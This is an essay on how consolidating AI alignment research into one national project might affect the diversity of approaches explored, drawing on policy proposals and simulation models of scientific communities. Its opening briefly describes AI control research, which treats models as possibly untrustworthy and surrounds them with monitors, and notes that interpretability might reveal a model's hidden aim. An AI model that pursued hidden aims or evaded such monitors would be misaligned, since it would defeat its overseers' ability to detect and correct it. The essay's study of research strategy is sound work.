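# Consolidating AI alignment research into one project: the effect on the diversity of ideas explored

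## What consolidation would change and what diversity means

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers take fundamentally different approaches. Some change how a model learns. For example, in Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, developers have a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a written list of principles, then train it towards the better answers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network's internal activity represents, which might reveal a hidden aim. Researchers in AI control assume the model may be untrustworthy however it was trained, and build monitors and restrictions around it. Theorists look for provable guarantees, borrowing from fields like cryptography. Nobody yet knows which of these approaches, if any, will work on systems far more capable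 than people.

AI companies, non-profit institutes, universities and government bodies do alignment research separately, with money from several funders. Consolidation means sharing funding or results, or putting researchers under one employer or one command. It can be as limited as two foundations pooling their grants or as extensive as a national laboratory hiring every alignment researcher in the country. Whether a national project would be a good idea overall depends partly on racing, security and the concentration of power, which are separate subjects. People disagree about the narrower question of how it would affect the range of ideas that researchers explore. Advocates say a national project would pay for ideas that the market ignores, while sceptics say that fewer projects will mean fewer ideas.

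### A spread of approaches that ends

Philosophers of science who build formal models of research communities use the term "transient diversity" for a range of approaches that lasts long enough for researchers to test them, then gives way to agreement on the best one. In the standard account, this diversity is valuable only for what people learn from it.

A research community can fail by agreeing on one approach too soon or by never agreeing. Suppose twenty groups each want a way to catch a model lying to its users. Method A is known to catch 60 lies in 100. Method B would catch 70, but in its first small trial it catches only 5 out of 10. If all twenty groups see that trial and choose A, nobody will run the trials that would correct the mistake. This is premature convergence, in which a community settles on one approach before a better one has had a fair test. If five groups keep working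 on B anyway, their combined results will approach 70 in 100, and the other fifteen can switch. After that, any group that still uses A misses ten more lies in every hundred than it would with B and teaches the others nothing new.

The standard account only partly fits alignment research. Two methods are rivals only if a developer has to pick one. A developer can use both Constitutional AI and an interpretability monitor on the same model, and if they miss different failures, the developer will want both even after all the evidence is in. Some of the diversity in alignment research may therefore be worth keeping permanently. The standard account applies best where choices exclude each other, which is common because an hour of a researcher's time or of a data centre's computing can go to only one thing.

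Asking whether two approaches would fail for different reasons is a more useful test of diversity than counting organisations or researchers. Methods that both depend on a model reporting honestly about itself will fail together, even if they have different names. One institute with four teams working on four different ideas has more diversity than ten companies that all train their models on human ratings of answers, since all ten will miss any fault the raters cannot see. Adding researchers doesn't necessarily add diversity either, because a thousand new ones may all join whatever is already popular.

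### Who has proposed consolidation, and in what form

In May 2023, Samuel Hammond proposed one version in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. The project would bring the heads of the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols, and it would compel participating companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research. It would also build secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks, give academics testbeds for studying the insides of large models, and provide a cloud platform for the government's own AI.

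Hammond would consolidate research by compelling company leaders to join a public-private venture under officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. They would follow a shared roadmap for the riskiest research while continuing their own projects. Yet much of Hammond's case is about variety. Hammond argues that market forces leave many kinds of AI models under-explored, since no company is eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an inefficient model because it is easier to interpret. Few outside researchers have unrestricted access to large models, and fewer still have the computing power for extensive tests, but a government could pay for both.

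Hammond also worries that the project would crowd out or duplicate existing work. The remedy is to give independent groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center a large say in the project's priorities, or even to recruit them to run it. Recruiting them would keep their ideas influential, but it might also end their independence, because the people best placed to say that the national agenda was wrong would then have written it themselves.

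In the Las Vegas Review-Journal opinion piece *How Trump can make AI safe*, Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of the technology firm AE Studio, treats variety as the whole purpose of a national programme. He wants "massively increased funding for neglected, moonshot approaches" to alignment, with several unconventional directions pursued at once, because more attempts give more chances of a breakthrough and scattered private efforts are not enough. That seems right as far as it goes, though it leaves open who picks the neglected approaches. An office that funds ten unconventional ideas supports more variety than a market that funds none of them. But if the programme has also absorbed the other funders, no one is left to fund an eleventh idea that the office dislikes.

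*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) starts from a scenario in which the US government has already taken direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The report takes no position on whether that would be wise. It recommends that the project give each safety agenda its own team, since it is unclear which agenda, if any, will yield results. The teams would meet regularly to discuss findings, and could merge to pursue one direction if it looked particularly promising.

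This is close to building transient diversity into an organisation's structure, and it shows how one employer could in principle pursue more approaches than several competing firms. The difficulty is the condition for merging. In the example of the twenty groups, Method A looked promising and Method B did not, and everybody would have heard about the bad trial at a regular meeting.

Some proposed national plans are looser. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and civilian. Their programme would fund alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, so that the country does not rely entirely on the current paradigm. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federal offices define research priorities in AI assurance and security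 and draw on existing expertise across universities, startups and companies. Under a plan like this, researchers would share an agenda but still work for separate employers.

### Merging AGI development is a different act

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought concludes that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear. Its tentative best guess is that centralising would be net bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought says in one line that fewer projects could mean less innovation, and lists this beside bureaucracy among the things that might slow the United States down relative to China, but doesn't explain how it would happen. Another of Forethought's points bears on alignment more directly. Competing companies have a reason to publish technical safety work, because it makes them look more responsible than their rivals,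 and a reason to scrutinise one another's systems, but a single project would lose both incentives.

All of this concerns building AGI. Alignment research can be merged without merging AGI development, or the other way around. A country could have one AGI project and dozens of outside alignment groups with access to its models, or five rival AGI companies that hand all their alignment work to a joint laboratory. The joint laboratory would do more to reduce the number of places where an alignment idea can be considered, even though the companies would still compete to build AGI.

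The two acts affect each other, because much alignment research needs the strongest models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to monopolise computing power and so in effect ban frontier training elsewhere, though lawyers could contest this. Alignment groups outside the project would then study whatever models it let them use.

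### Plans and institutions in late 2026

Several plans reported in autumn 2026 resemble a merger of alignment research but stop short of one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a self-regulatory standards body modelled on the US regulator of brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027 and without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports. The companies' research teams would stay separate, but a common test can push everyone's research towards methods that pass it.

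Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for public ownership because oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. Nationalisation would put the companies' alignment teams under one owner, even if nobody merged their work. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends a fallback plan in case the world fails to agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would stop together for as long as their joint lead lasted, perhaps two months or six, and spend the time on alignment research with very advanced AI. That would leave little time to try several approaches, test them fairly and agree on one.

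AI Forge, a programme of DARPA (the US military's advanced research agency) and the National Science Foundation, comes closer to a shared national agenda. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working under deliberate attack). The list draws on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies (DARPA, 2026) and on the views of government agencies. University-led teams will propose projects, and a forum of universities, companies and officials will fund and manage them. The organisers will revisit the challenges every six months. Here too, the stated motive is to reach problems that private industry leaves underexplored because they lack a commercial use.

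GovSignals' *About AI Forge* counted 129 participating institutions before any project was active. The number of organisations is a poor measure of diversity. AI Forge is unlikely to pay for an idea outside the 15 challenges, however many universities join.

Britain has consolidated grant selection but not the research itself. *The Alignment Project*, run by the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers up to £1 million from an international coalition. When OpenAI added money, it left selection to the institute's existing process, so the extra funding supported more projects without adding a new judge of which ones deserved support. The institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

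The US government's AI safety centre, which might seem the natural home for a national project, has a small budget and unstable leadership. It is a division of the Commerce Department that assesses new AI models. Its name recently changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change is in line with a September order, announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in.

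CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and according to two former officials its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. But a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

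Hammond's Foundation for American Innovation proposal imagined spending several billion dollars. Sums like that are available for AI. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. But a national alignment project would have to start somewhere other than CAISSI or rebuild the centre first. CAISSI no longer publishes, which makes it poorly suited to sharing results.

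### Four changes

Consolidation can change four things about how alignment researchers work, though a given plan may change only one or two. Britain's pooled grants, for example, affect little besides funding decisions, while a single national laboratory could change all four.

1. Results spread faster. Teams with the same employer or a regular meeting hear of one another's findings in days. A good idea travels sooner, and so does a misleading early failure.
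2. Fewer bodies decide what gets funding. Someone with an unusual idea has fewer places to take it, though a very large funder can afford gambles that would ruin a small one.
3. Researchers' incentives change. People who now compete for credit, customers or reputation would answer to a plan, and whoever draws up the plan can spread them over many approaches or put them all on one.
4. Everyone uses the same tools. Common data centres, models, tests and AI research assistants let small groups do work they could never afford alone. If those tools have a blind spot, every group has it.

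## How fast sharing of results can end a search too early

By speeding up the sharing of results, consolidation could lead researchers to abandon a better method too early, even though each of them sees more evidence. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), simulated research communities on a computer and found that some did better when their members saw fewer of one another's results. None of the simulated researchers were careless or biased, but those who saw every result were more likely to end up with the worse of two methods, because one run of bad luck could turn them all against the better one at once.

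*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) calls this the Zollman effect and shows that it occurs under much narrower conditions than Zollman first thought. A merged alignment programme would let everyone see everyone's results, so it matters how the effect arises and when it disappears.

### A good method and an unlucky batch

Zollman took the model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who published it in 1998. In this model, called a two-armed bandit, people choose repeatedly between two options and can learn each option's success rate only by trying it.

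Method A is old, and everyone knows it succeeds half the time. Method B is new, and its success rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e. Everyone knows the value of e, which is small, but nobody knows which rate is the true one. In the simulations the true rate is 0.5 + e, so B is better, and the question is whether the community will find out.

Each simulated researcher, or agent, starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. Agents above 50% use B and the rest use A. In each round, every agent uses its favoured method n times and counts the successes. It then updates its confidence by Bayes' rule, using its own count and those of its neighbours, the agents whose results it can see. A run ends when everyone uses A or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that B is better.

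Suppose someone uses B n times and succeeds k times. If B is the better method, the probability of that exact sequence of successes and failures is (0.5 + e)^k × (0.5 − e)^(n − k). If B is the worse method, the two rates swap places. Dividing one probability by the other gives the update:

new odds that B is better = old odds × ((0.5 + e)/(0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

The exponent, 2k − n, is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Results from A don't appear in the formula, because A succeeds half the time whichever rate B has.

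This example uses e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the values that Rosenstock and colleagues give for Zollman's simulations. An agent is 53% confident in B, so its odds are 53 to 47, or 1.128. It uses B 1,000 times and gets 480 successes, while the better method would average 501. Successes minus failures is −40, so the agent multiplies its odds by (0.501/0.499)^(−40), or about 0.852. The new odds are 0.961, a confidence of about 49%, so the agent drops B.

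It made no mistake in reasoning, and its luck wasn't very bad. A method with a true success rate of 0.501 will succeed 480 times or fewer in about one out of ten batches of 1,000 trials. It will succeed fewer than 500 times in 46 out of 100 batches.

An agent that drops B can return to it if a neighbour still uses B, because the agent keeps seeing B's results and a good batch can raise its confidence back above 50%. The error becomes permanent when the last user of B drops it. After that, every result comes from A and multiplies the odds by 1, so everyone's confidence stays fixed below 50%.

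The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the community takes up B when B is the worse method, each batch adds to the evidence against it, and people go back to A. Zollman notes that the community always reaches the right answer in that case. So the model covers the permanent loss of a good new idea, as when doctors neglected the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers for decades, but not the permanent adoption of a bad one.

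### Why a ring of researchers holds on longer

Zollman compared three patterns of contact. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. In a cycle, the agents form a ring and each sees only the results of its two neighbors. A wheel is a cycle with an added agent at the hub, who sees everyone's results and whose results everyone sees.

The batch of 480 successes multiplies the odds that B is better, as judged by anyone who sees it, by 0.852. By itself, this turns any agent whose confidence is between 50% and 54% against B. In a complete network of ten, all the agents see the batch in the same round, while in a cycle only three do. If some of the other seven are using B, they keep using it, and their later batches may still show its real advantage.

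In Zollman's own, smaller example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour the new treatment try it. It really is better, but each trial has a 40% chance of coming out slightly against it, and both do. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Once all four researchers have seen both trials, their confidence falls to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so nobody uses the treatment again. If the most confident researcher had seen only one trial, their confidence would have fallen only to about 56%, and they would have run another.

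Over 10,000 simulated runs of each network, the cycle settled on B more often than the wheel, and the wheel more often than the complete network. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six agents. Density, the share of possible links that exist, was the best predictor of success, and less dense networks succeeded more often. Four of the five most reliable six-agent networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the community in two.

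Two further measurements show that the extra links make agents quicker to change methods. After a round in which B had done worse than expected, about four times as many agents changed methods in a complete six-agent network as in the most reliable one. When only one agent still used B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no B users a round later. Both networks receive one new batch of results in that case, so the batch itself can't explain the difference. Zollman's explanation is that agents in the complete network hold beliefs closer to 50%, so a single batch can change which method they choose.

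Bala and Goyal had already found something similar in an infinitely long line of agents. If each agent sees only its immediate neighbours' results, the line is certain to settle on the better method. If everyone also sees the results of a few agents, called a "royal family", the line can settle on the worse one. In Zollman's survey of small networks, the harm came from the number of links, and inequality in how many links each agent had did not correlate with success. In this model, one laboratory that everybody reads does less damage than a merger in which everybody reads everybody.

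Sparse contact also slows the spread of good results. The five fastest six-agent networks were all complete or at most three links short of complete. Across all the six-agent networks, the success rate lay between 80% and 90%, while the average time to success ranged from 200 to 1,400 rounds, and sometimes a small gain in reliability took much more time. Zollman does not say whether reliability or speed matters more. Limiting contact suits a community that must get the answer right however long it takes, but not one that needs an answer quickly.

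### Stubbornness can do the same job

The 2007 model artificially limits B to two possible success rates. In 2010 Zollman published a version in which agents consider every rate from 0 to 1. As Rosenstock and colleagues describe it, two numbers set each agent's starting belief. They work like counts of remembered successes and failures, and the agent learns by adding new results to them. When the counts started small, at no more than four each, sparse networks again did best.

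New results change an agent's estimate less when its starting tally is large. For example, suppose two agents both put A's success rate at 0.5. One starts with a tally for B of 3 successes and 2 failures, an estimated rate of 0.6. After a batch with 480 successes in 1,000 trials, its estimate falls to 0.481 and it abandons B. The other starts with 3,000 successes and 2,900 failures, an estimate of 0.508. The same batch lowers its estimate only to 0.504, so it continues with B.

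When Zollman let the starting tallies run into the thousands, the order of the networks reversed. Among seven agents, the complete network became the most reliable. Large tallies make agents stubborn, so they don't give up a method after one bad batch. Seeing everyone's results therefore does them no harm, and it gives them the evidence they need to change their minds eventually. The cycle became the least reliable because its agents were stubborn and also saw little evidence. Many of these communities had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, which also counts as a failure in this model.

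This is more encouraging for a consolidated programme than the 2007 result. The regular meetings in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would produce a nearly complete network, but the project could still keep pursuing several approaches if each team had to stay with its agenda for a fixed period, whatever it learned at the meetings. The same rule would do harm if the teams also kept their work secret from one another.

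### How narrow the effect is

Zollman wrote in 2007 that the ranking of the three networks held at any setting of the model. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by comparing the cycle with the complete network over a wide range of success rates, batch sizes and community sizes, with at least 10,000 runs at each setting. For most settings, they found no difference in reliability.

The update formula shows why. At a success rate of 0.501, random variation in a batch of 1,000 swamps the signal, but at 0.525 it rarely does. The table covers ten agents and batches of 1,000. Its second and third columns follow from the model's arithmetic, and the last column gives Rosenstock and colleagues' findings.

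| B's true success rate | Batches scoring below 500 | Average trials of B needed to go from 50% to 99.99% confidence | Lead of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 1,150,000 | clear |
| 0.51 | 25% | about 11,500 | under 2 percentage points |
| 0.525 | 5% | about 1,840 | none |

An advantage of two and a half percentage points is small, but two batches of this size are usually enough to make it obvious. Communities of every shape then get the right answer, although the cycle takes longer to reach it.

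The size of the community also matters, because a large one collects so much evidence in each round that one unlucky batch has little effect. With 100 agents and B back at 0.501, the hardest case in the table, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and took about 20 rounds on average. The cycle succeeded in 100% but took about 1,977 rounds, almost a hundred times as long for about nine more successes per thousand runs.

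Holding B at 0.51, Rosenstock and colleagues varied the batch size from 10 to 10,000 and found that the effect was strongest when batches were small. Agents need about the same total evidence to reach a conclusion whatever the batch size, but with small batches they reconsider more often along the way, each time based on a short and possibly misleading string of results.

For small advantages, the average evidence in a batch depends on e² × n. A one-point advantage tested on ten cases at a time is therefore about as hard to detect, per batch, as a tenth-of-a-point advantage tested on a thousand. Many real experiments are small, so the dangerous range is wider than the table suggests, and the potential loss is larger. If a community wrongly settles for a method with a success rate of 0.5 when the alternative's rate is 0.501, it loses one success per thousand cases, which few people would notice.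 If the alternative's rate is 0.51, it loses one per hundred for as long as it uses the worse method.

The model also gives B an advantage at the start. It draws agents' initial confidence at random, so about half of them begin by using B. A large field protects a new idea only if enough people are trying it. An idea with one or two supporters in a field of a hundred has much less protection than these figures imply, because a few bad batches of results can lead all of its supporters to abandon it.

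In Rosenstock and colleagues' version of Zollman's model, the effect never reversed, so extra contact made communities faster but never measurably more accurate. Rosenstock and colleagues still think people should worry somewhat less about the effect, because nobody knows whether real research communities, including alignment, are in the range where it occurs. They also find the usual advice to limit contact odd, because it helps only when good data are scarce, and following it means ignoring some of the data researchers have.

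They suggest three alternatives: more stubborn researchers, more exploratory ones, and a standard for how much evidence a field needs before it accepts or rejects an approach. An evidence standard could help because larger pools of trials mislead less often. If B's success rate is 0.501, a batch of 1,000 trials points the wrong way 46% of the time, compared with about 26% for 100,000 trials and about 2% for a million. A central programme could collect a pool that large sooner than scattered groups could, but only if nobody acted on the first few thousand trials.

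### Researchers who keep exploring

Agents in the models so far always use the method they think best. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's (2016) model, each agent usually picks the option with the best average record, but with a fixed probability it tries the other one. The eight agents are connected in a cycle or a complete network. They choose between a safe option that always yields 0 and a risky one that yields 1 on average but varies so much that it yields less than 0 about 46% of the time.

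The cycle earned more on average when agents rarely explored, and the complete network earned more when they explored often. This fits the original trap, in which a community loses B forever only if everyone stops trying it. If each agent retries B now and then, new evidence keeps coming in, and it helps for everyone to see it. Rosenstock and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with exploration rates of 5% and 35%, though both advantages shrank as the risky option became more clearly better.

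So a fully connected community can do very well if its members explore enough, but they may not want to. In the later review *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman describes exploration as a public good, because the explorer tries an option that is probably worse and everyone who sees the result benefits. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that scientists left to themselves explore too little, and that in some situations a field would gain from actively encouraging unpopular, risky work. Open sharing makes free-riding easier, since nobody has to run an experiment to learn from it. An organisation that merges research teams and shares all their results may therefore have to assign people to explore. Habits that suit a lone researcher may also not suit a large team, since Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks found that the performance of several common learning rules for bandit problems depends crucially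 on the social setting in which people use them.

Other ways to keep a search open are less appealing. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) surveys models in which mild confirmation bias helps a community, because biased people stay with a theory longer than the evidence warrants. Moderate distrust between two groups can help in the same way. Ignoring the findings of a marginalised group also prolongs the search, but that group gets most of the benefit because it listens to everyone. Wu and O'Connor reject several such mechanisms as impractical or unethical.

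One of the models they discuss is relevant to AI companies. Wu simulated a community in which a small group reads everybody's results but keeps its own private, as industrial scientists often do. The secretive group reached the truth more often because the others, with less evidence to go on, spent longer on unpromising options and in effect did the group's exploring for it. Secrecy did keep the search from ending too early, but only the secretive group benefited. Wu and O'Connor favour rules that make companies share research, which is close to Hammond's idea of compelling AI companies to collaborate on safety.

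Another argument for contact applies when some participants have a stake in the answer. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which biased agents try to pull the community towards their own view, and better-connected networks did better. A real example of such an agent is a company that wants its own safety method to look good.

### When researchers argue with one another

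Scientists who see bad results often look for what went wrong with the experiment, whereas an agent in a bandit model becomes less confident in the option it tried and may abandon it. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) includes this habit of scientists, and in its simulations densely connected groups of scientists perform well.

Each theory in their model is a branching tree of hypotheses, and a researcher needs 30 simulated days to investigate one hypothesis fully. While investigating, researchers discover that findings in a rival theory attack some hypotheses. They look for answers nearby in their own theory, and a hypothesis counts as defended if every attack on it has an answer. Every few rounds they compare theories, and they move to a rival if it has enough more defended hypotheses than their own. Reading other people's findings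 takes time away from research.

The model had 10 to 100 researchers in small groups, and Borg and colleagues varied the probability that researchers would share findings outside their own group. When each group started on a single theory, groups that always shared their findings finished sooner than groups that sometimes did, and succeeded about as often. Groups that never shared were the slowest and succeeded least often. Researchers who hid attacks on their own theory also did worse when the groups were in contact.

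The definition of success here is weaker than Zollman's. A run counts as successful if no rival has more researchers than the best theory, even if some researchers disagree. But this measure would still detect the failure that Zollman worried about, in which the whole community abandons the best theory. The likelier reason for the different result is that researchers in this model respond to bad news by searching for a reply. Like stubbornness, this makes them less likely to abandon a good theory too early, even when they see everyone's results.

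A follow-up by Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019), *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, makes it harder to draw general advice from this work. They modeled four ways for researchers to judge theories and two kinds of caution: waiting until a rival has looked better repeatedly, and demanding a minimum lead before switching. Diversity was clearly associated with efficient inquiry only when researchers preferred theories with a larger body of solid findings. Caution helped fully connected communities under that rule, but it made no difference or did harm under the other rules and in less connected communities. Borg and colleagues conclude that the value of diversity depends heavily on the model used.

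Zollman's review accepts that the argumentation models behave differently, and attributes this to how agents share information and whether they will tell others about criticism of their own position. It keeps a narrower version of the original claim, which is that in both bandit problems and problems with many possible solutions, diversity helps when the problem is hard but has little value when it is easy.

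### Sharing evidence and sharing verdicts

Agents in bandit models share raw results, but people in real organisations often hear only the conclusion, such as that another team tried an idea and it doesn't work. Economists have studied this situation using models of information cascades, which Zollman's review explains with the example of a bag of marbles.

A bag holds either mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. You are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, so your marbles and theirs together are either evenly split or four to two for red. The second person's "red" adds slightly to the evidence for red, though that person may have drawn the same marbles as you and followed the first. You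 say "red" too, and so does everyone after you. The whole line can be wrong even when a count of all the marbles drawn would have given the right answer.

Sharing more would solve this problem, because participants would see each other's marbles. Similarly, a research programme that circulates only summaries and rankings could end up with less useful knowledge than one that circulates data.

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, study both kinds of message in one model. Their "pluralist" agents hold beliefs about what each of two rival theories predicts and, separately, about which theory is right. "Monist" agents have a single set of estimates. The example is a simplified version of an 18th-century dispute about burning. Things that burn should get lighter if they release a substance, as in the phlogiston theory, and heavier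 if they take one up, as in the oxygen theory.

In the main experiment, 24 agents on a complete network first saw evidence for phlogiston. After 80 rounds the evidence changed to favour oxygen, but only four agents saw the change clearly, while the other twenty got faint signals. The twenty switched almost completely to oxygen when agents told one another which theory they favoured, but had not done so by the end of the simulation when agents kept this private. Sharing only predictions made the twenty slower to change their minds than no communication, though their predictions improved a little.

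In another experiment, one group of eight saw only how much gas was taken up during burning, and a second group of eight saw only changes in weight. The groups exchanged predictions and still ended up with opposite theories. Once they also shared which theory they favoured, both settled on oxygen. Teams can therefore communicate and still hold different theories, depending on what they share.

Hallgren and colleagues also compared networks. The correction spread fastest on the complete network and the wheel, and was still spreading on the cycle when the run ended. This doesn't refute Zollman, because their agents can't fall into the trap he describes. Both theories stay available throughout and nobody chooses experiments, so evidence about an unpopular theory keeps arriving whether or not anyone works on it. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge this and propose studying agents who choose their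 own experiments next. A network that can spread the verdict of four well-informed people to twenty others could presumably spread a mistaken verdict just as well.

### What the remedies cost

In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compare five factors that affect whether a community settles too early: how densely its members are connected, how many there are, how strong their prior beliefs are, whether their learning methods adapt, and whether weak ties (occasional links) connect otherwise separate groups. They find that reducing contact is only one of several ways to make a community more accurate. They also find that greater accuracy often takes far more resources, and say that anyone applying these models to real institutions should consider this.

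With 100 agents each running 1,000 trials a round, the complete network takes about 20 rounds, or 2 million trials, while the cycle takes 1,977 rounds, or nearly 198 million trials. In the model, the extra trials aren't wasted, because each one is also a use of the method. In a laboratory, where every trial takes staff and computing time, they would be a very large expense for a gain of less than one percentage point in reliability.

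The other remedies also have drawbacks. A larger community needs more researchers and more money. Stubborn researchers keep using a worse method after the evidence is in, and exploratory ones spend part of every year on options they expect to fail. A single programme could still adopt these remedies more easily than isolation, which would mean giving up the fast exchange that was a reason to merge. Isolation would also take more time. Under a plan like Alexander's, which leaves only months for the research, a slow and nearly infallible network is of little use, and it would probably be better to share everything and assign some teams to methods that the early results have made unpopular.

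## How copying the best approach narrows a search, and how separate teams delay it

In the two-armed bandit, both methods exist from the start, and the community only has to find out which is better. It can settle on the worse one if an unlucky batch of data misleads it. Much of alignment research is a search for methods that don't exist yet. Researchers have to assemble an approach from many smaller choices, and nobody has tried most of the combinations. They can get stuck even when all their results are accurate, if everyone has copied the same approach and small improvements to it don't lead to a better one.

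### Searching a rugged landscape

Biologists devised the standard model of this problem, the NK model, in the 1980s to study how genes work together. An approach is a string of N yes-or-no decisions, written as ones and zeros. Each decision contributes between 0 and 1 to the approach's value, and the size of the contribution depends on that decision and on K others. The value of the whole approach is the average contribution:

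value = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

When K is 0, the decisions are independent, so a team can settle them one at a time, and small improvements always lead to the best approach. When K is higher, changing one decision alters how much other decisions contribute, and the landscape of possible approaches becomes rugged. A rugged landscape has local optima, which are approaches that no single change improves even though a better one exists.

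Research often involves changes that help only in combination. A tool for reading a network's internal activity may be useless on a network that wasn't trained to be readable. Training a network to be readable may reduce its performance and bring no benefit until someone has the tool. A team that tries only one of these changes will get worse results.

An approach might consist of three yes-or-no decisions, written as 1 or 0, and score the average of their contributions, each of which depends on all three decisions. Suppose 000 scores 0.6, any approach with one 1 scores 0.5, any with two scores 0.7, and 111 scores 0.9. The contributions in 000 might be 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65. Changing the first decision to yes raises its own contribution to 0.8 but cuts the other two to 0.35 each, so the average drops to 0.5. If the decisions were independent and each yes lowered the score by 0.1, 111 would score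 only 0.3. It scores 0.9 because the three yes decisions work better together.

A team at 000 has no reason to move, since any one change lowers its score. A second team, at 100, scores 0.5. If it copies the team at 000, it gains 0.1 immediately but is then stuck too. If it works alone and tests one change at a time, two of its three possible changes lead to a score of 0.7, and from there the only improvement is 111. The third leads to 000. So a team that accepts the first improvement it finds has a two-in-three chance of reaching the best approach.

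Suppose there are ten teams, one at 000 and nine at strings with a single 1. If they all copy the best approach on the first day, all ten stay at 0.6 permanently. If the nine work alone until they can't improve further, about six will reach 111, and the chance that none does is 1 in 19,683. When the teams then compare results, all ten can move to 0.9.

The only difference is when the teams copy. More data wouldn't have helped the teams that copied early, because 000 really does score 0.6. The stricter standard of evidence that Rosenstock and colleagues suggest for bandit problems therefore wouldn't help here.

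### Copying the best, the most common or anything better

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman ran the NK model with agents on a network. Each agent copied its best neighbour's solution if that was better than its own, and otherwise tried changing one of its own decisions. On complex problems, agents in well-connected networks did better in the short run but worse in the long run. A fully connected network eventually did worse than a lattice, in which agents are connected only to those closest to them. On simple problems, dense networks did best because there were no local optima to get stuck on, so good solutions only had to spread.

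In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found that a different copying rule can reverse this result. They put 100 agents on ten networks and gave them a problem with N = 15 and K = 7, which has 32,768 possible approaches. In each of 200 rounds, an agent looked at the solutions of three or nine randomly chosen contacts. Depending on the community, it considered either the best solution in this sample or the most common one. Under both rules, the agent adopted that solution only if it was better than its current one, and otherwise tried changing one decision.

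When agents copied the best of three solutions, networks that spread solutions slowly scored higher. The correlation between a network's average score and its diameter, the number of steps between its two most distant members, was 0.83. When agents copied the most common of three solutions, fast networks scored higher, and the correlation was −0.77. Ten networks is a small sample for a correlation, and some had the same diameter. But copying the most common solution gave higher scores than copying the best on all ten networks.

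The rule of copying the most common solution delays copying until the community has explored. Everyone starts with a different solution, so no solution in an agent's sample is more common than the others, and the agent works alone. Agents begin to copy only after several of them have reached the same solution. On complex problems, agents did better under both rules when they looked at three contacts instead of nine, because they found fewer early solutions to copy and kept exploring. But agents who never copied did worse than those who copied the most common solution among three contacts, because their good solutions didn't spread.

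*Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) made a smaller change to Lazer and Friedman's rule. Agents copied a random neighbour from among those scoring higher than they did, instead of the highest-scoring one. They had over a million possible approaches to search (N = 20). Compared with communities that copied the best neighbour, those using Wu's rule started more slowly but finished with higher scores in more than 74% of the settings tried, including every setting where agents copied at most every second round.

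Wu's rule, under which agents follow anyone doing better than they are, splits the community. If three approaches score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, agents who follow the best all go to the third, while agents using Wu's rule spread out over all three and try to improve each. The groups need time to do this, because if agents copy in every round, one group may find a modest improvement and draw the others away before they find a larger one.

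In Wu's simulations, adding connections between agents sharply lowered their final scores when they followed the best performer, but scores stayed high when they followed anyone doing better than themselves. A merged programme could therefore share everything without narrowing its search, as long as people don't all respond to the same result in the same way.

Free-riding is a problem here too. Wu also simulated a mixed community, in which 40% of agents followed anyone better and the rest followed the best. Its final result fell between those of the two pure communities. The agents who followed the best scored higher early on and later shared in the others' discoveries. Wu suggests guaranteed funding for exploratory work, and notes that some researchers will do it for fun. A single employer could also assign some teams to the second- or third-best approach, whereas rival companies can't direct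 one another's teams.

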